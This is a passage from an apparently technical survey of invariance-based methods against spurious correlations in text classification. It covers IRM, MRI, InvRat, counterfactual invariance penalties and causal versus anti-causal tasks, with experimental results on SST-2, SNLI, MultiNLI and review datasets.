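𝔼[f(Xᵉ) | Yᵉ = y] = 𝔼[f(Xᵉ′) | Yᵉ′ = y].

The practical version of Huh and Baidya's method, MRI-v1, compares the average product of output and label, 𝔼[f(X)Y], across environments. For the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ in Kamath and colleagues' problem, this average is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one training environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other. The two are equal only if w₂, the weight on the shortcut, is zero. More generally, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if the environments outnumber those features and vary enough.

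MRI-v1 assumes that the distribution of the label stays the same across environments. In the three-variable regression example, the variance of Y doubles from 20 to 40, so the average product for "predict X₁" doubles too. MRI-v1 therefore rejects this rule, and the best linear predictor it allows is zero.

### Selecting words by their invariance

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, developed a method for text that selects a short *rationale*, a subset of the words, and predicts the label from those words alone. Ordinary rationale methods look for the most predictive words, so they often select shortcuts. The invariant version, InvRat, adds the condition that knowing the environment must not improve the prediction:

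maximise I(Y; Z), subject to Y ⊥ E | Z.

Z is the rationale and I(Y; Z) is the information it contains about the label. Further constraints keep the rationale short and mostly continuous.

InvRat uses three neural networks. A generator selects the rationale, one predictor sees only the rationale, and another also sees the environment. If Lᵢ is the loss of the first predictor and Lₑ the loss of the one that knows the environment, the generator minimises

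Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ),

where h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t. In the worked example, the best predictor from the shortcut has an average loss of 0.423 without the environment and 0.413 with it. The true feature's loss is 0.562 either way. With h(t) = t, the generator prefers the true feature when λ exceeds about 14. Since both predictors are neural networks, the comparison can detect differences that IRMv1's scaling test misses, but it is reliable only if both are close to their best possible loss. The generator also has to train against one of them, which makes optimisation harder than with a fixed penalty.

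The environments do not have to change the shortcut directly. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the label matches a binary cause 90% of the time, and an effect of the label matches the label 90% of the time. If the cause is present in 50% of the examples in one environment and 60% in another, the probability of a positive label given the effect rises from 90% to 92.6%, while the probability given the cause stays at 90%.

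In their first experiment, the researchers added a comma or full stop to the start of each sentence in IMDB film reviews. The punctuation matched the sentiment 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but 10% and 30% in the test environments. A standard method that selects the most predictive words selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and had 72.3% test accuracy. InvRat never selected it and reached 87.1%. The researchers chose the settings on validation data where the punctuation matched the sentiment half the time, so model selection already favoured models that ignored it.

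Their second experiment used beer reviews that rate several aspects, such as appearance, aroma and palate. The ratings are correlated, so a comment on palate may predict the aroma score. They formed two training environments of 5,000 reviews each, according to how well the other ratings predicted the target rating. They then compared 20-word rationales with human annotations of the sentences about each aspect. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, followed by validation accuracy. The "three-player" baseline has a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale.

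| Aspect | Most predictive words | Three-player baseline | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 / 77.7% | 14.5 / 82.6% | 53.5 / 81.3% |
| Aroma | 34.3 / 78.9% | 35.8 / 83.0% | 42.6 / 81.9% |
| Palate | 21.6 / 77.1% | 22.6 / 79.8% | 48.0 / 80.5% |

InvRat's rationales agreed much better with the annotations for appearance and palate than the three-player baseline's did, although the two models had similar accuracy. Accuracy alone would not have shown that they used different parts of the reviews. With 10-word rationales for aroma, the two models were almost tied.

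Selecting words works best when the shortcut and the true signal are in different words, as they are in both experiments. It is less suited to a word like "not", which a classifier can use both as a shortcut and as part of the meaning. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) later applied the method to toxic language, where the shortcut is often harder to separate from the signal.

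### Balancing the loss and the penalty

Even a well-chosen penalty can conflict with the ordinary loss during training. In the worked example for IRMv1, the best predictor still relies slightly on the shortcut, no matter how large λ is. Raising λ reduces this reliance but, as Huh and Baidya note, makes training unstable and slow.

They recommend the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which adds a second term for each environment:

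minimise R(f) + λ Σₑ cₑ(f)² + Σₑ νₑcₑ(f).

R is the average risk, and cₑ measures how far the predictor is from meeting the condition in environment e. For IRMv1, cₑ is the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier w. The numbers νₑ start at zero, and each training step adds to them according to the remaining violation. The penalty on a small violation therefore grows as long as the violation persists, even if λ stays at a moderate value such as 10.

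This helps enforce a condition but cannot correct one that allows the wrong predictor, as IRMv1's condition does in Kamath and colleagues' problem. Huh and Baidya find that IRMv1 fails in the same way on a regression problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, where MRI-v1 allows only the correct solution.

The network also has to learn useful features before a penalty can affect which ones it relies on. Krueger and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST help explain why IRMv1 benefits from a period of ordinary training first. Under ERM, accuracy on the coloured training images soon reached about 85%, the level achievable from colour alone, but accuracy on greyscale images kept improving. The network was still learning about shape even though its predictions mainly followed colour.

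The best time to raise the IRM or V-REx penalty was when the network began to overfit, as shown by a widening gap between training and validation accuracy. By then it had learned predictive features but had not yet memorised the training examples, which makes both penalties vanish. The validation images had the same average correlation between colour and label as the training images, so choosing the time this way does not require test data. Krueger and colleagues caution that they derived the rule from Colored MNIST and had not tested it on another task.

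## How spurious correlations arise in text and which invariance each calls for

The methods described so far enforce conditions that often conflict. Some require features to have the same distribution in every environment, others require this only within each class, and IRM requires the same classifier to be best in every environment. A good text classifier meets different conditions depending on how the text, the label and the shortcut became related.

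### Causal and anti-causal tasks

A task is *causal* if the text gives rise to the label, and *anti-causal* if the label gives rise to the text. Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful is causal, because they read the review before they vote. Predicting a film's genre from a plot description is anti-causal, because the genre shapes the plot and the words that describe it. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treat one part of the data as the cause of another if it came first and someone produced the other part from it.

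The direction matters because a cause can usually change without changing how it produces its effect. In a causal task, the mix of texts P(X) may change while P(Y | X), which a classifier learns, stays the same. In an anti-causal task, P(X | Y) is the stable part, and P(Y | X) can change with the class proportions. Jin and colleagues therefore expect models for causal tasks to adapt more easily to new data sources, and report that about 30 published studies have results consistent with this.

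The causal direction of a task depends on how its data were produced. Predicting the intent of a message is anti-causal if writers state their intent before writing, but causal if other people read the messages and label them. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about passages they had already seen, so the answer came first, whereas Natural Questions starts from search queries, so the question came first. Veitch and colleagues treat natural language inference as anti-causal because crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a required label, although the premise existed before the label.

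Sentiment is harder to classify as causal or anti-causal. Jin and colleagues call it anti-causal because the writer's opinion shapes the review. Eisenstein points out that the label may instead come from an annotator, who has to go by the text, whatever the writer had in mind. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024), Lyu, Jin and colleagues tried to determine the causal direction for individual reviews. They assume that reviewers who work out their opinion while writing give a rating close to the average sentiment of their sentences. Reviewers who start from a gut feeling should follow the "peak-end rule" from psychology and give a rating close to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. Of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 56% fitted the first pattern better and 44% the second. For app reviews, 39% fitted the first better and 61% the second. This evidence is indirect, since Lyu and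 colleagues could not ask the reviewers how they wrote, but it gives some reason to doubt that a whole dataset has one direction.

The same dispute exists for images. Arjovsky and colleagues recount Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal, because the writer's idea of a digit produces the pixels. They also give the opposite view, that the task is causal because people assigned the labels after looking at the images.

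### Three sources of a spurious correlation

Let Z be a property of the text that should not affect the prediction, such as its tone, and let the cue be the words that reveal Z. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways the cue can become correlated with the label Y, and test IRM on each.

The label may produce the cue:

Y → Z → cue.

A crowd worker who has to write a contradiction negates the premise with the word "not". Colored MNIST has the same structure, because each digit's colour depends on its label.

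A hidden common cause U, or *confounder*, may affect both:

Y ← U → Z → cue.

Veitch and colleagues give the example of book reviewers who are more upbeat than clothing reviewers. If book reviews also receive more helpful votes, product type is a common cause of tone and votes, so a positive tone predicts helpfulness even if it does not make a review more helpful.

Finally, the correlation may come from the selection of examples:

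Y → S ← Z → cue,

where S records whether an example entered the dataset. Suppose that half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, and that a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If every romantic comedy reaches that number but only good horror films do, all the horror films in the dataset are good, compared with half of the romantic comedies. Genre then predicts quality in the dataset but not among films in general.

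When a hidden common cause U affects both the label and the cue, whether IRM can reject the cue depends on which part of the causal graph varies across environments. Suppose that U is present in half the examples, that the label is positive 80% of the time when U is present and 20% when it is absent, and that the cue matches U 90% of the time. The label is then positive in 74% of the examples with the cue. If the cue matches U 99% of the time in another environment, that share rises to 79%, and IRM can detect the change and reject the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues vary this link between U and the cue in their experiments.

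If the effect of U on the label varies instead, the mechanism that produces the label is unstable, and they conclude that IRM cannot find a robust predictor. If only the frequency of U changes, every mechanism stays the same, but the best prediction still changes. For example, if U is present in only 20% of examples, the 74% falls to 62%. IRM then needs other information in the text whose relation to the label does not depend on how common U is.

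### Counterfactual invariance

One way to find out whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant property is to change that property and see whether the prediction changes. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not alter the predicted sentiment. Veitch and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. They call f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when switching Z from one value to another never alters the prediction:

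f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this definition on them directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions on observed data that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet. Such a predictor uses only X₀, the part of the text that Z does not affect, so the conditions follow from how X₀ and Z are connected:

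- In an anti-causal task, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The label affects X₀ and is associated with Z, so X₀ and Z are also associated. This association disappears among examples with the same label.
- In a causal task with a hidden common cause and no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z. Here X₀ and Z are independent, and comparing only examples with the same label would create an association. If an uninformative review has many helpful votes, for example, it probably had generous readers, which makes it more likely to be an upbeat book review.
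- In a causal task with selection and no hidden common cause, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Selection links X₀ to Z through the label, and holding the label fixed removes the link. This case also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, which means that once X₀ and Z are known, the rest of the text says nothing more about the label.

Each condition gives a training penalty. For a binary label and a binary property, the two penalties are

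marginal: D(f | Z = 0, f | Z = 1)

conditional: D(f | Z = 0, Y = 0; f | Z = 1, Y = 0) + D(f | Z = 0, Y = 1; f | Z = 1, Y = 1),

where D is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions of predictions. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. Unlike IRM, this method needs only one environment, but it requires a label for Z or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for tone. Later work applies the idea to reward models, which score the answers of language models during training.

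A penalty of zero does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the penalty compares distributions and not individual texts. If changing the tone raised the prediction for some reviews and lowered it equally for others, the distributions could still match.

Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new data in which the causal graph and the class proportions stay the same and only the hidden common cause or the selection changes. In an anti-causal task, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all such predictors on the new data. For causal tasks, the guarantee also requires a purely spurious association. If there is a hidden common cause, its effect on the label must also simply add to that of the text, since otherwise the best prediction for the same text could differ between environments.

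A counterfactually invariant predictor may discard useful information. For example, a phrase that appears only when both the label and Z are positive indicates a positive label with certainty in every environment. But changing Z would remove the phrase, so the predictor has to ignore it.

### Matching and mismatched penalties on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they trained the model to predict whether a review's rating was high or low, and added one of two meaningless suffixes to every "and" and "the". The suffix matched the rating in only 30% of the training reviews, so a model could improve its training accuracy by predicting the opposite of the rating the suffix stood for. They treat this task as anti-causal because reviewers write to explain their rating, so the conditional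 penalty is the right one. When they swapped the suffixes in test reviews, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% with the best version of the marginal one. The marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only with a very large loss of accuracy.

They then trained models to ignore a review's tone, using its star rating as a proxy. The causal task was to predict whether a review had many helpful votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing". To test the models, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to tone than it was with no penalty.

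In the training data, 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones had the "Clothing" tag. A perfect classifier would reproduce these rates, but the marginal penalty pushes the two rates to be equal. A classifier that assigns the tag to half of each group can be right at most 80% of the time. To reach 80%, it has to wrongly add the tag to some positive reviews and wrongly omit it from some negative ones, so it must use the tone. The conditional penalty is zero for a perfect classifier, so it doesn't have this effect.

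The researchers also varied the correlation between tone and label in the test data. A rule that predicts the opposite of the tone is right 70% of the time in training but only 20% of the time on test data where tone and label match in 80% of the reviews. In the helpfulness task, BERT without a penalty did worse than chance on such data. The matching penalty improved accuracy under these shifts and lowered it somewhat on data like the training set. The researchers created the correlations artificially, using real reviews. For the clothing task, they selected reviews to obtain the correlation they wanted, and for helpfulness they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

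In MultiNLI, negation words were correlated with contradictions, and the researchers had not created this correlation themselves. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty was no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

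### Known environments and unknown shortcuts

Often the shortcut is unlabelled, but the source of each text is known. Wang and Veitch (2022) extend the analysis to this situation in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. They assume that causal relationships are the same in every environment E and that only the distribution of a hidden common cause changes. Three families of causal structure are then possible, and each requires its own condition on the representation Φ.

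| Structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Detecting an eye disease from photographs whose lighting varies between clinics | Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome: the input affects the label, and so does the hidden cause | Predicting the helpfulness of reviews of different product types | Φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant: the input contains both causes and effects of the label | Predicting a disease from many medical tests, with patient demographics as a confounder | Y ⊥ E given Φ(X) |

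IRM's condition corresponds to the last row. In the confounded-outcome case, the hidden cause can change how the text relates to the label in any way, so there is usually no invariant predictor without further assumptions. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) likewise finds that the correct constraint depends on how the label and the unwanted attribute are related. If the true features vary with the environment, only constraints that compare examples within the same environment remain valid.

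Wang and Veitch suggest that mismatches of this kind explain some of the mixed results of invariance methods. Many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, and an earlier comparison found that matching features within each class consistently beat matching them overall. Wang and Veitch made this connection after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than the review experiments, where Veitch and colleagues predicted which penalty would work.

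### Label shift

A change in class proportions that leaves P(X | Y) unchanged is called *label shift*. It creates a problem for IRM in anti-causal tasks even when there is no shortcut. Suppose that the word "murder" appears in 40% of thriller descriptions and 5% of romance descriptions on every website. If a share π of a site's films are thrillers and the rest are romances, Bayes' rule gives

P(thriller | "murder") = 0.40π / [0.40π + 0.05(1 − π)].

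On a site with equal numbers of thrillers and romances, the probability that a film is a thriller given the word "murder" is 0.89. On a site where only 10% of the films are thrillers, it is 0.47, so the best guess changes from thriller to romance. The word's meaning and its frequency within each genre are the same on both sites, but no single classifier based on it can be optimal on both. IRM would therefore reject "murder" as if it were a shortcut.

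In terms of log-odds, the prediction is

log(0.40/0.05) + log(π/(1 − π)).

The word "murder" adds 2.08 to the log-odds of a thriller on both sites, while the class proportions add 0 on the balanced site and −2.20 on the other. Wang and Veitch remove this difference by giving every environment the same reference proportions. With a balanced reference, each thriller on the second site gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each romance a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The probability of a thriller given "murder" is then 0.89 on both sites, so a version of IRM that uses these weights can keep the word as a feature.

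The same correction does harm in a causal task. Suppose reviews with detailed measurements have an 80% chance of being helpful on every site. On one site, 50% of all reviews are helpful, and on another only 20% are, because fewer reviews there are detailed. The relation between detail and helpfulness is already invariant. If we reweight the second site so that half of its reviews count as helpful, the 80% becomes 94% there, and an invariant feature appears unstable. Wang and Veitch note that people who use IRM routinely balance the classes, often without reporting it, and so change the causal assumption behind the method.

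They also show that varying the class proportions across environments makes IRM fail on a simplified version of Colored MNIST. The original version has the same proportions in every environment, so, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, matching features within each class could solve it equally well. Matching would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed across environments. For example, if one environment had more sevens among the digits from 5 to 9, the shapes within that class would differ even though their relation to the label did not.

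A moderate label shift after training does limited damage to an anti-causal classifier that uses only invariant features. Its risk on new data is its old risk with each class's contribution multiplied by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one. If thrillers fall from 50% to 10% of the films and romances make up the rest, the multipliers are 0.2 for thrillers and 1.8 for romances, so the risk can rise by at most 80%.

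### Which correlations are spurious in language

The methods so far assume that someone can say which properties should not matter. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a rule that avoids judging each case separately. They argue that in language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, so every correlation between one word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not rely on it alone.

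They model human bias in data collection as a process that rejects some examples. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but that whoever assembles the dataset discards a negative review containing it with probability r. The chance that a review with "amazing" is positive then becomes

1/(2 − r),

which is two thirds for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias but makes it easier to detect. If a word's expected rate is p₀ and its observed rate in n examples is p, the test statistic is

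z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

A rate of 52% where 50% is expected gives z = 0.4 with 100 examples and z = 4 with 10,000.

In SNLI, the test finds very many such words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label. To see whether these associations affect models, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that class than for the 50 least associated. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in context.

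Their rule depends on the purpose of the classifier. They accept that the word "amazing" is useful when the aim is only to sort film reviews accurately, and call it a distraction only when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Eisenstein agrees that correlations with single words can be a warning sign, but shows that predicting the label is different from affecting it. In his pizza example, a word predicts the label without affecting it. The reverse is also possible. If the sentences "it was delicious", "it wasn't disappointing", "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't delicious" are equally common, every word appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, so no word predicts the label by itself. Yet adding or removing the negation, or changing the adjective, flips the label.

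Such perfect balance is very unlikely in real data, so nearly every word will violate Gardner and colleagues' rule. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that are informative about the label even though changing them should not change it. This still doesn't explain why many researchers worry about a correlation with "not" but accept one with "delicious", since both words affect the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* addresses such cases with two probabilities. A cue's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cue to an example without that label would produce it. The name "Spielberg" in a film review has low values for both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in "the differential will not grow" is necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient,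 so a classifier should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

The paper compares an irrelevant cue, "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, with a necessary one, the share of words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. The researchers balanced the labels, trained a model on examples with one value of the cue and tested it on examples with the other. Accuracy barely depended on the punctuation. But a model trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different skills, such as knowledge of synonyms to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and knowledge of the world to infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

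Removing information about overlap from the model's representation also greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group, whereas removing information about the punctuation had little effect.

Necessary cues also make evaluation harder. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. An invariance test works for "Spielberg", which is irrelevant to the label, but not for the word "not", which can change it. Testing whether a model relies on word overlap alone requires high-overlap pairs with different labels, and the result depends on how one builds them. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large was correct for 93.6% of those from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from the HANS test set. HANS also requires understanding constructions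 that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so the lower score reflects more than reliance on overlap.

Strict counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for a necessary cue, because the correct label changes with the cue. Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty could still succeed on negation in MultiNLI because it only compares predictions among examples with the same correct label, so a classifier that uses "not" correctly incurs no penalty. IRM's condition can also allow such a cue. A rule based on "not" alone can fail the condition while one that combines "not" with the premise satisfies it, provided that the combined rule is equally reliable in every environment.

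## Controlled tests on text

Ordinary text datasets rarely record which cues are shortcuts or how reliable each one is in each source, so three groups of researchers chose a cue and set its reliability themselves. They planted the cue in the text, or resampled the examples, so that it matched the label more often in one training environment than in the other. They then tested models on data where the cue was misleading. IRM usually beat ERM, by margins ranging from less than 1 to 100 percentage points.

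### Punctuation planted in film reviews

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a text version of Colored MNIST. They took SST-2, a collection of about 67,000 labelled sentences from film reviews, split it at random into two environments and flipped 25% of the labels. They then assigned a full stop to one class and an exclamation mark to the other, and ended every sentence with one of these marks. The mark matched the label 80% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the out-of-distribution test set. It does not change the sentiment of a sentence such as "A smile on your face", so a classifier can judge sentiment without it.

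Their classifier averages fixed vectors for the words in a sentence and passes the result through a small neural network, so it ignores word order. The table gives accuracy on new sentences from each environment.

| Model | Mark matches 80% | Mark matches 90% | Mark matches 10% (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| ERM without planted marks | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |
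| Most common label | 50.3% | 50.2% | 52.2% |

IRMv1 did about as well on the OOD test as a model given text without the planted punctuation. The words were a weak signal. A model of this kind gets about 80% of the original SST-2 labels right, so with 25% of the labels flipped, it would match about 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of them, while the punctuation matched 85%.

Each test set had only about 290 sentences, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about three points. The difference between ERM and IRMv1 is far larger. But Choe and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the three test sets, including the OOD set. As with Colored MNIST, someone without OOD labels might not have found these settings.

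The text experiment used a single gap between environments, 80% against 90%. Choe and colleagues studied other gaps only on coloured digits, where they kept the average match between colour and label at 80% and widened the gap between the two environments. IRMv1 beat ERM at any gap, did better than chance once the gap reached five points, and approached the accuracy of a greyscale network as the gap widened. Adding environments within the same range did not help, with OOD accuracy at 70.1% for two environments and 68.4% for ten. IRMv1's OOD accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 58.6% with ten, while the greyscale network stayed at about 72%.

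They also varied the true signal by giving the two environments different rates of label noise. IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy when the rates differed by five points. At ten points, the same as the gap for colour, accuracy was close to 50%, and with larger differences the network relied more on colour. IRMv1 therefore seems to rely on whichever feature is more stable, even if neither is perfectly stable. This matters for text because annotators and writing styles may also change how well the wording predicts the label.

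In slides presenting the work, Choe and colleagues note that many existing datasets lack suitably varied environments, and that ERM could work just as well if the training examples are varied enough.

### From a toy task to BERT

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on natural language inference in three increasingly realistic settings. They describe a shortcut by its *bias prevalence*, the share of examples that contain it, and its *bias strength*, how often it agrees with the label in those examples. In the punctuation experiment, prevalence was 100% and strength was 80% or 90%.

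In their toy task, the premise and the hypothesis are each a single letter, a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters are the same. Neither letter predicts the label by itself, so a model has to compare them. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels and added a second letter to the hypothesis, which matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the labels were clean and the added letter always indicated the wrong label. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% on the test, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%. ERM's scores are almost exactly those of a rule that uses only the added letter, and IRM's are almost exactly those of a rule that only compares the original two letters.

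The researchers then added one of three artificial markers, one for each label, to the start of every hypothesis in SNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This time they added no label noise.

| Model | Marker matches 80% | Marker matches 33% | Marker never matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
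| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

When the marker never matched, ERM scored 9.8 points lower than the model trained without markers. IRM recovered 4.3 of those points. The result hardly changed when Dranker and colleagues used ordinary words such as "obligatory" and "scholarly" as markers.

IRM had less to gain than in the toy task because ERM relied less on the shortcut. BERT can label about 90% of SNLI correctly from the sentences, compared with 80% from the marker alone. ERM still got 79.2% right when every marker was wrong, so it must usually have used the sentences rather than the marker.

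### Building environments with a bias-only model

Experimenters cannot set the strength of a real shortcut in this way, because it is part of the sentences. Dranker and colleagues first estimate how strongly each example shows the shortcut, then choose examples to get the strength they want:

1. Train a *bias-only model*, whose input contains the suspected shortcut but not the whole problem. For cues in the hypothesis, this is BERT without the premise. For word overlap, it is a small network that uses features such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise.
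2. Score every training example with a version of this model that has not trained on it. To do this, divide the data into four parts, train on three and score the fourth.
3. Call an example *unbiased* if the predicted probabilities are close to uniform. If the model is confident, call the example *aligned* when the prediction is right and *misaligned* when it is wrong. Discard examples whose top two labels have similar probabilities.
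4. Sample from the three groups to build each environment.

With m aligned, n misaligned and k unbiased examples, an environment has

strength = m/(m + n) and prevalence = (m + n)/(m + n + k).

For instance, an environment of 1,000 examples with a strength of 70% and a prevalence of 68% needs 476 aligned, 204 misaligned and 320 unbiased examples.

A model that associates negation with contradiction would correctly label "The bikers didn't stop in the town" a contradiction when the premise has three bikers stopping there. It would give the same label to "A woman isn't wearing any shoes" when the premise describes a barefoot woman, and would be wrong. The first pair would be aligned with the association and the second misaligned.

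The researchers studied hypothesis cues in SNLI and word overlap in MultiNLI, with strengths of 70% and 90% in the two training environments. Average prevalence was 82% for hypothesis cues and 52% for overlap. Negation alone is much rarer than 82%, but the bias-only model combines all the cues it can find in the hypothesis. For overlap, they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class and averaged F1 over the two resulting classes. The table shows means over five runs, with standard deviations for the misaligned examples.

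| Shortcut and model | Unbiased | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis cues, ERM (accuracy) | 84.5% | 97.4% | 62.6% ± 1.2 |
| Hypothesis cues, IRM (accuracy) | 82.6% | 91.4% | 65.1% ± 2.3 |
| Word overlap, ERM (F1) | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| Word overlap, IRM (F1) | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

For hypothesis cues, IRM gained 2.5 points on misaligned examples but lost 6.0 on aligned ones. For overlap, the gain of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.9, so it could be due to chance. It also came entirely from entailed pairs with little overlap, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 59.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points across the IRM runs. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.8%.

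The misaligned examples may also be inherently harder. Five annotators labeled each SNLI test example, and two of the five disagreed with the majority on 31% of the misaligned examples, compared with 11% of the aligned ones. The selection procedure makes such a gap likely, because an example with a doubtful label is more likely to contradict a confident prediction. Even an unbiased model might therefore score well below 90% on the misaligned examples.

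A wider gap between environments helped modestly. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) repeated the SNLI experiment with 100,000 examples and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They made the difference in strength as large as possible by putting all the aligned examples in one environment and all the misaligned ones in the other, and they divided the unbiased examples so that prevalence was equal. IRM reached 56.9% on misaligned examples, compared with 52.6% for ERM, but lost 2.4 points on aligned examples. They chose their settings on validation data that resembled the training data.

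The gains may also be small because of the kind of shortcut involved. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk by one of Dranker's co-authors, classes negation and word overlap as necessary cues, unlike planted punctuation. A model that relies less on them may therefore also lose information it needs. IRM's lower accuracy on unbiased examples is consistent with this.

Dranker and colleagues also tested the models on two outside challenge sets and found no gain from IRM. One set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which use the same words even though the first sentence does not entail the second. On three types of non-entailed pairs, ERM scored between 0.4% and 5.8%, and IRM between 0.2% and 1.8%. On the other set, made of SNLI pairs with rewritten premises, ERM scored 58.6% and IRM 59.2%, a difference well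 within the variation between runs.

They suggest that IRM reduces the bias that varies between its training environments but not other biases. HANS is a hard test of this because it also requires models to handle constructions that are rare in the training data.

The talk by He also describes a more direct way to use a bias-only model than turning its scores into environments for IRM. During training, the bias-only model's predicted probabilities are multiplied by those of the main model, so the main model learns mostly what the bias-only model gets wrong. The main model then makes predictions alone. With a bias-only model built on word overlap, F1 on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 36.4 to 57.7, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Dranker and colleagues, because the training data differed.

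### Strength, prevalence and data size

Dranker and colleagues next varied strength, prevalence and the number of training examples separately. They measured accuracy or F1 on examples where the shortcut was always wrong.

IRM improved as the shortcut became more prevalent. With planted markers, it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. The researchers suggest that the penalty reflects the shortcut's instability more clearly when more examples contain the shortcut.

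The formula for the penalty supports this. Suppose a share α of the examples contains the shortcut, and the model's probabilities are right on average for the rest. Then only the examples with the shortcut contribute to the gradient, so the penalty is proportional to α², while the reduction in loss from using the shortcut is proportional to α. The λ needed to offset that reduction is therefore proportional to 1/α. In the worked example for IRMv1, every example contained the shortcut, and λ had to exceed about 62 before the true feature alone had a lower objective than ERM's mixture. With a prevalence of 10%, the threshold would be about 620.

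As the shortcut became more reliable in training, ERM did worse on the reversed test. IRM held roughly steady with planted markers and declined with real biases, though less than ERM. IRM's advantage when the shortcut is highly reliable therefore comes from ERM declining more rather than from IRM improving.

For real biases, ERM did better than IRM when training data were scarce. IRM overtook ERM at several of the larger sizes for hypothesis cues, but only at the largest size, about 150,000 examples, for word overlap. With planted markers, IRM matched or beat ERM at every size from 25,000 to 500,000 examples, though its results varied more at the smaller sizes.

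Some IRM runs had near-chance accuracy even on the training data, apparently because the models had converged to a constant output. These failures occurred in the experiments on real biases, where fixing strength and prevalence exactly had left less data to train on. A user could detect and discard such runs without OOD data. Dranker and colleagues kept them in their results. Most of the remaining runs beat ERM when the bias was strong or prevalent.

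### Three shortcut sources and a frozen encoder

Dranker and colleagues built all their environments by varying bias strength. Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as finding limited benefits when the genres of MultiNLI served as environments, but it describes no such experiment.

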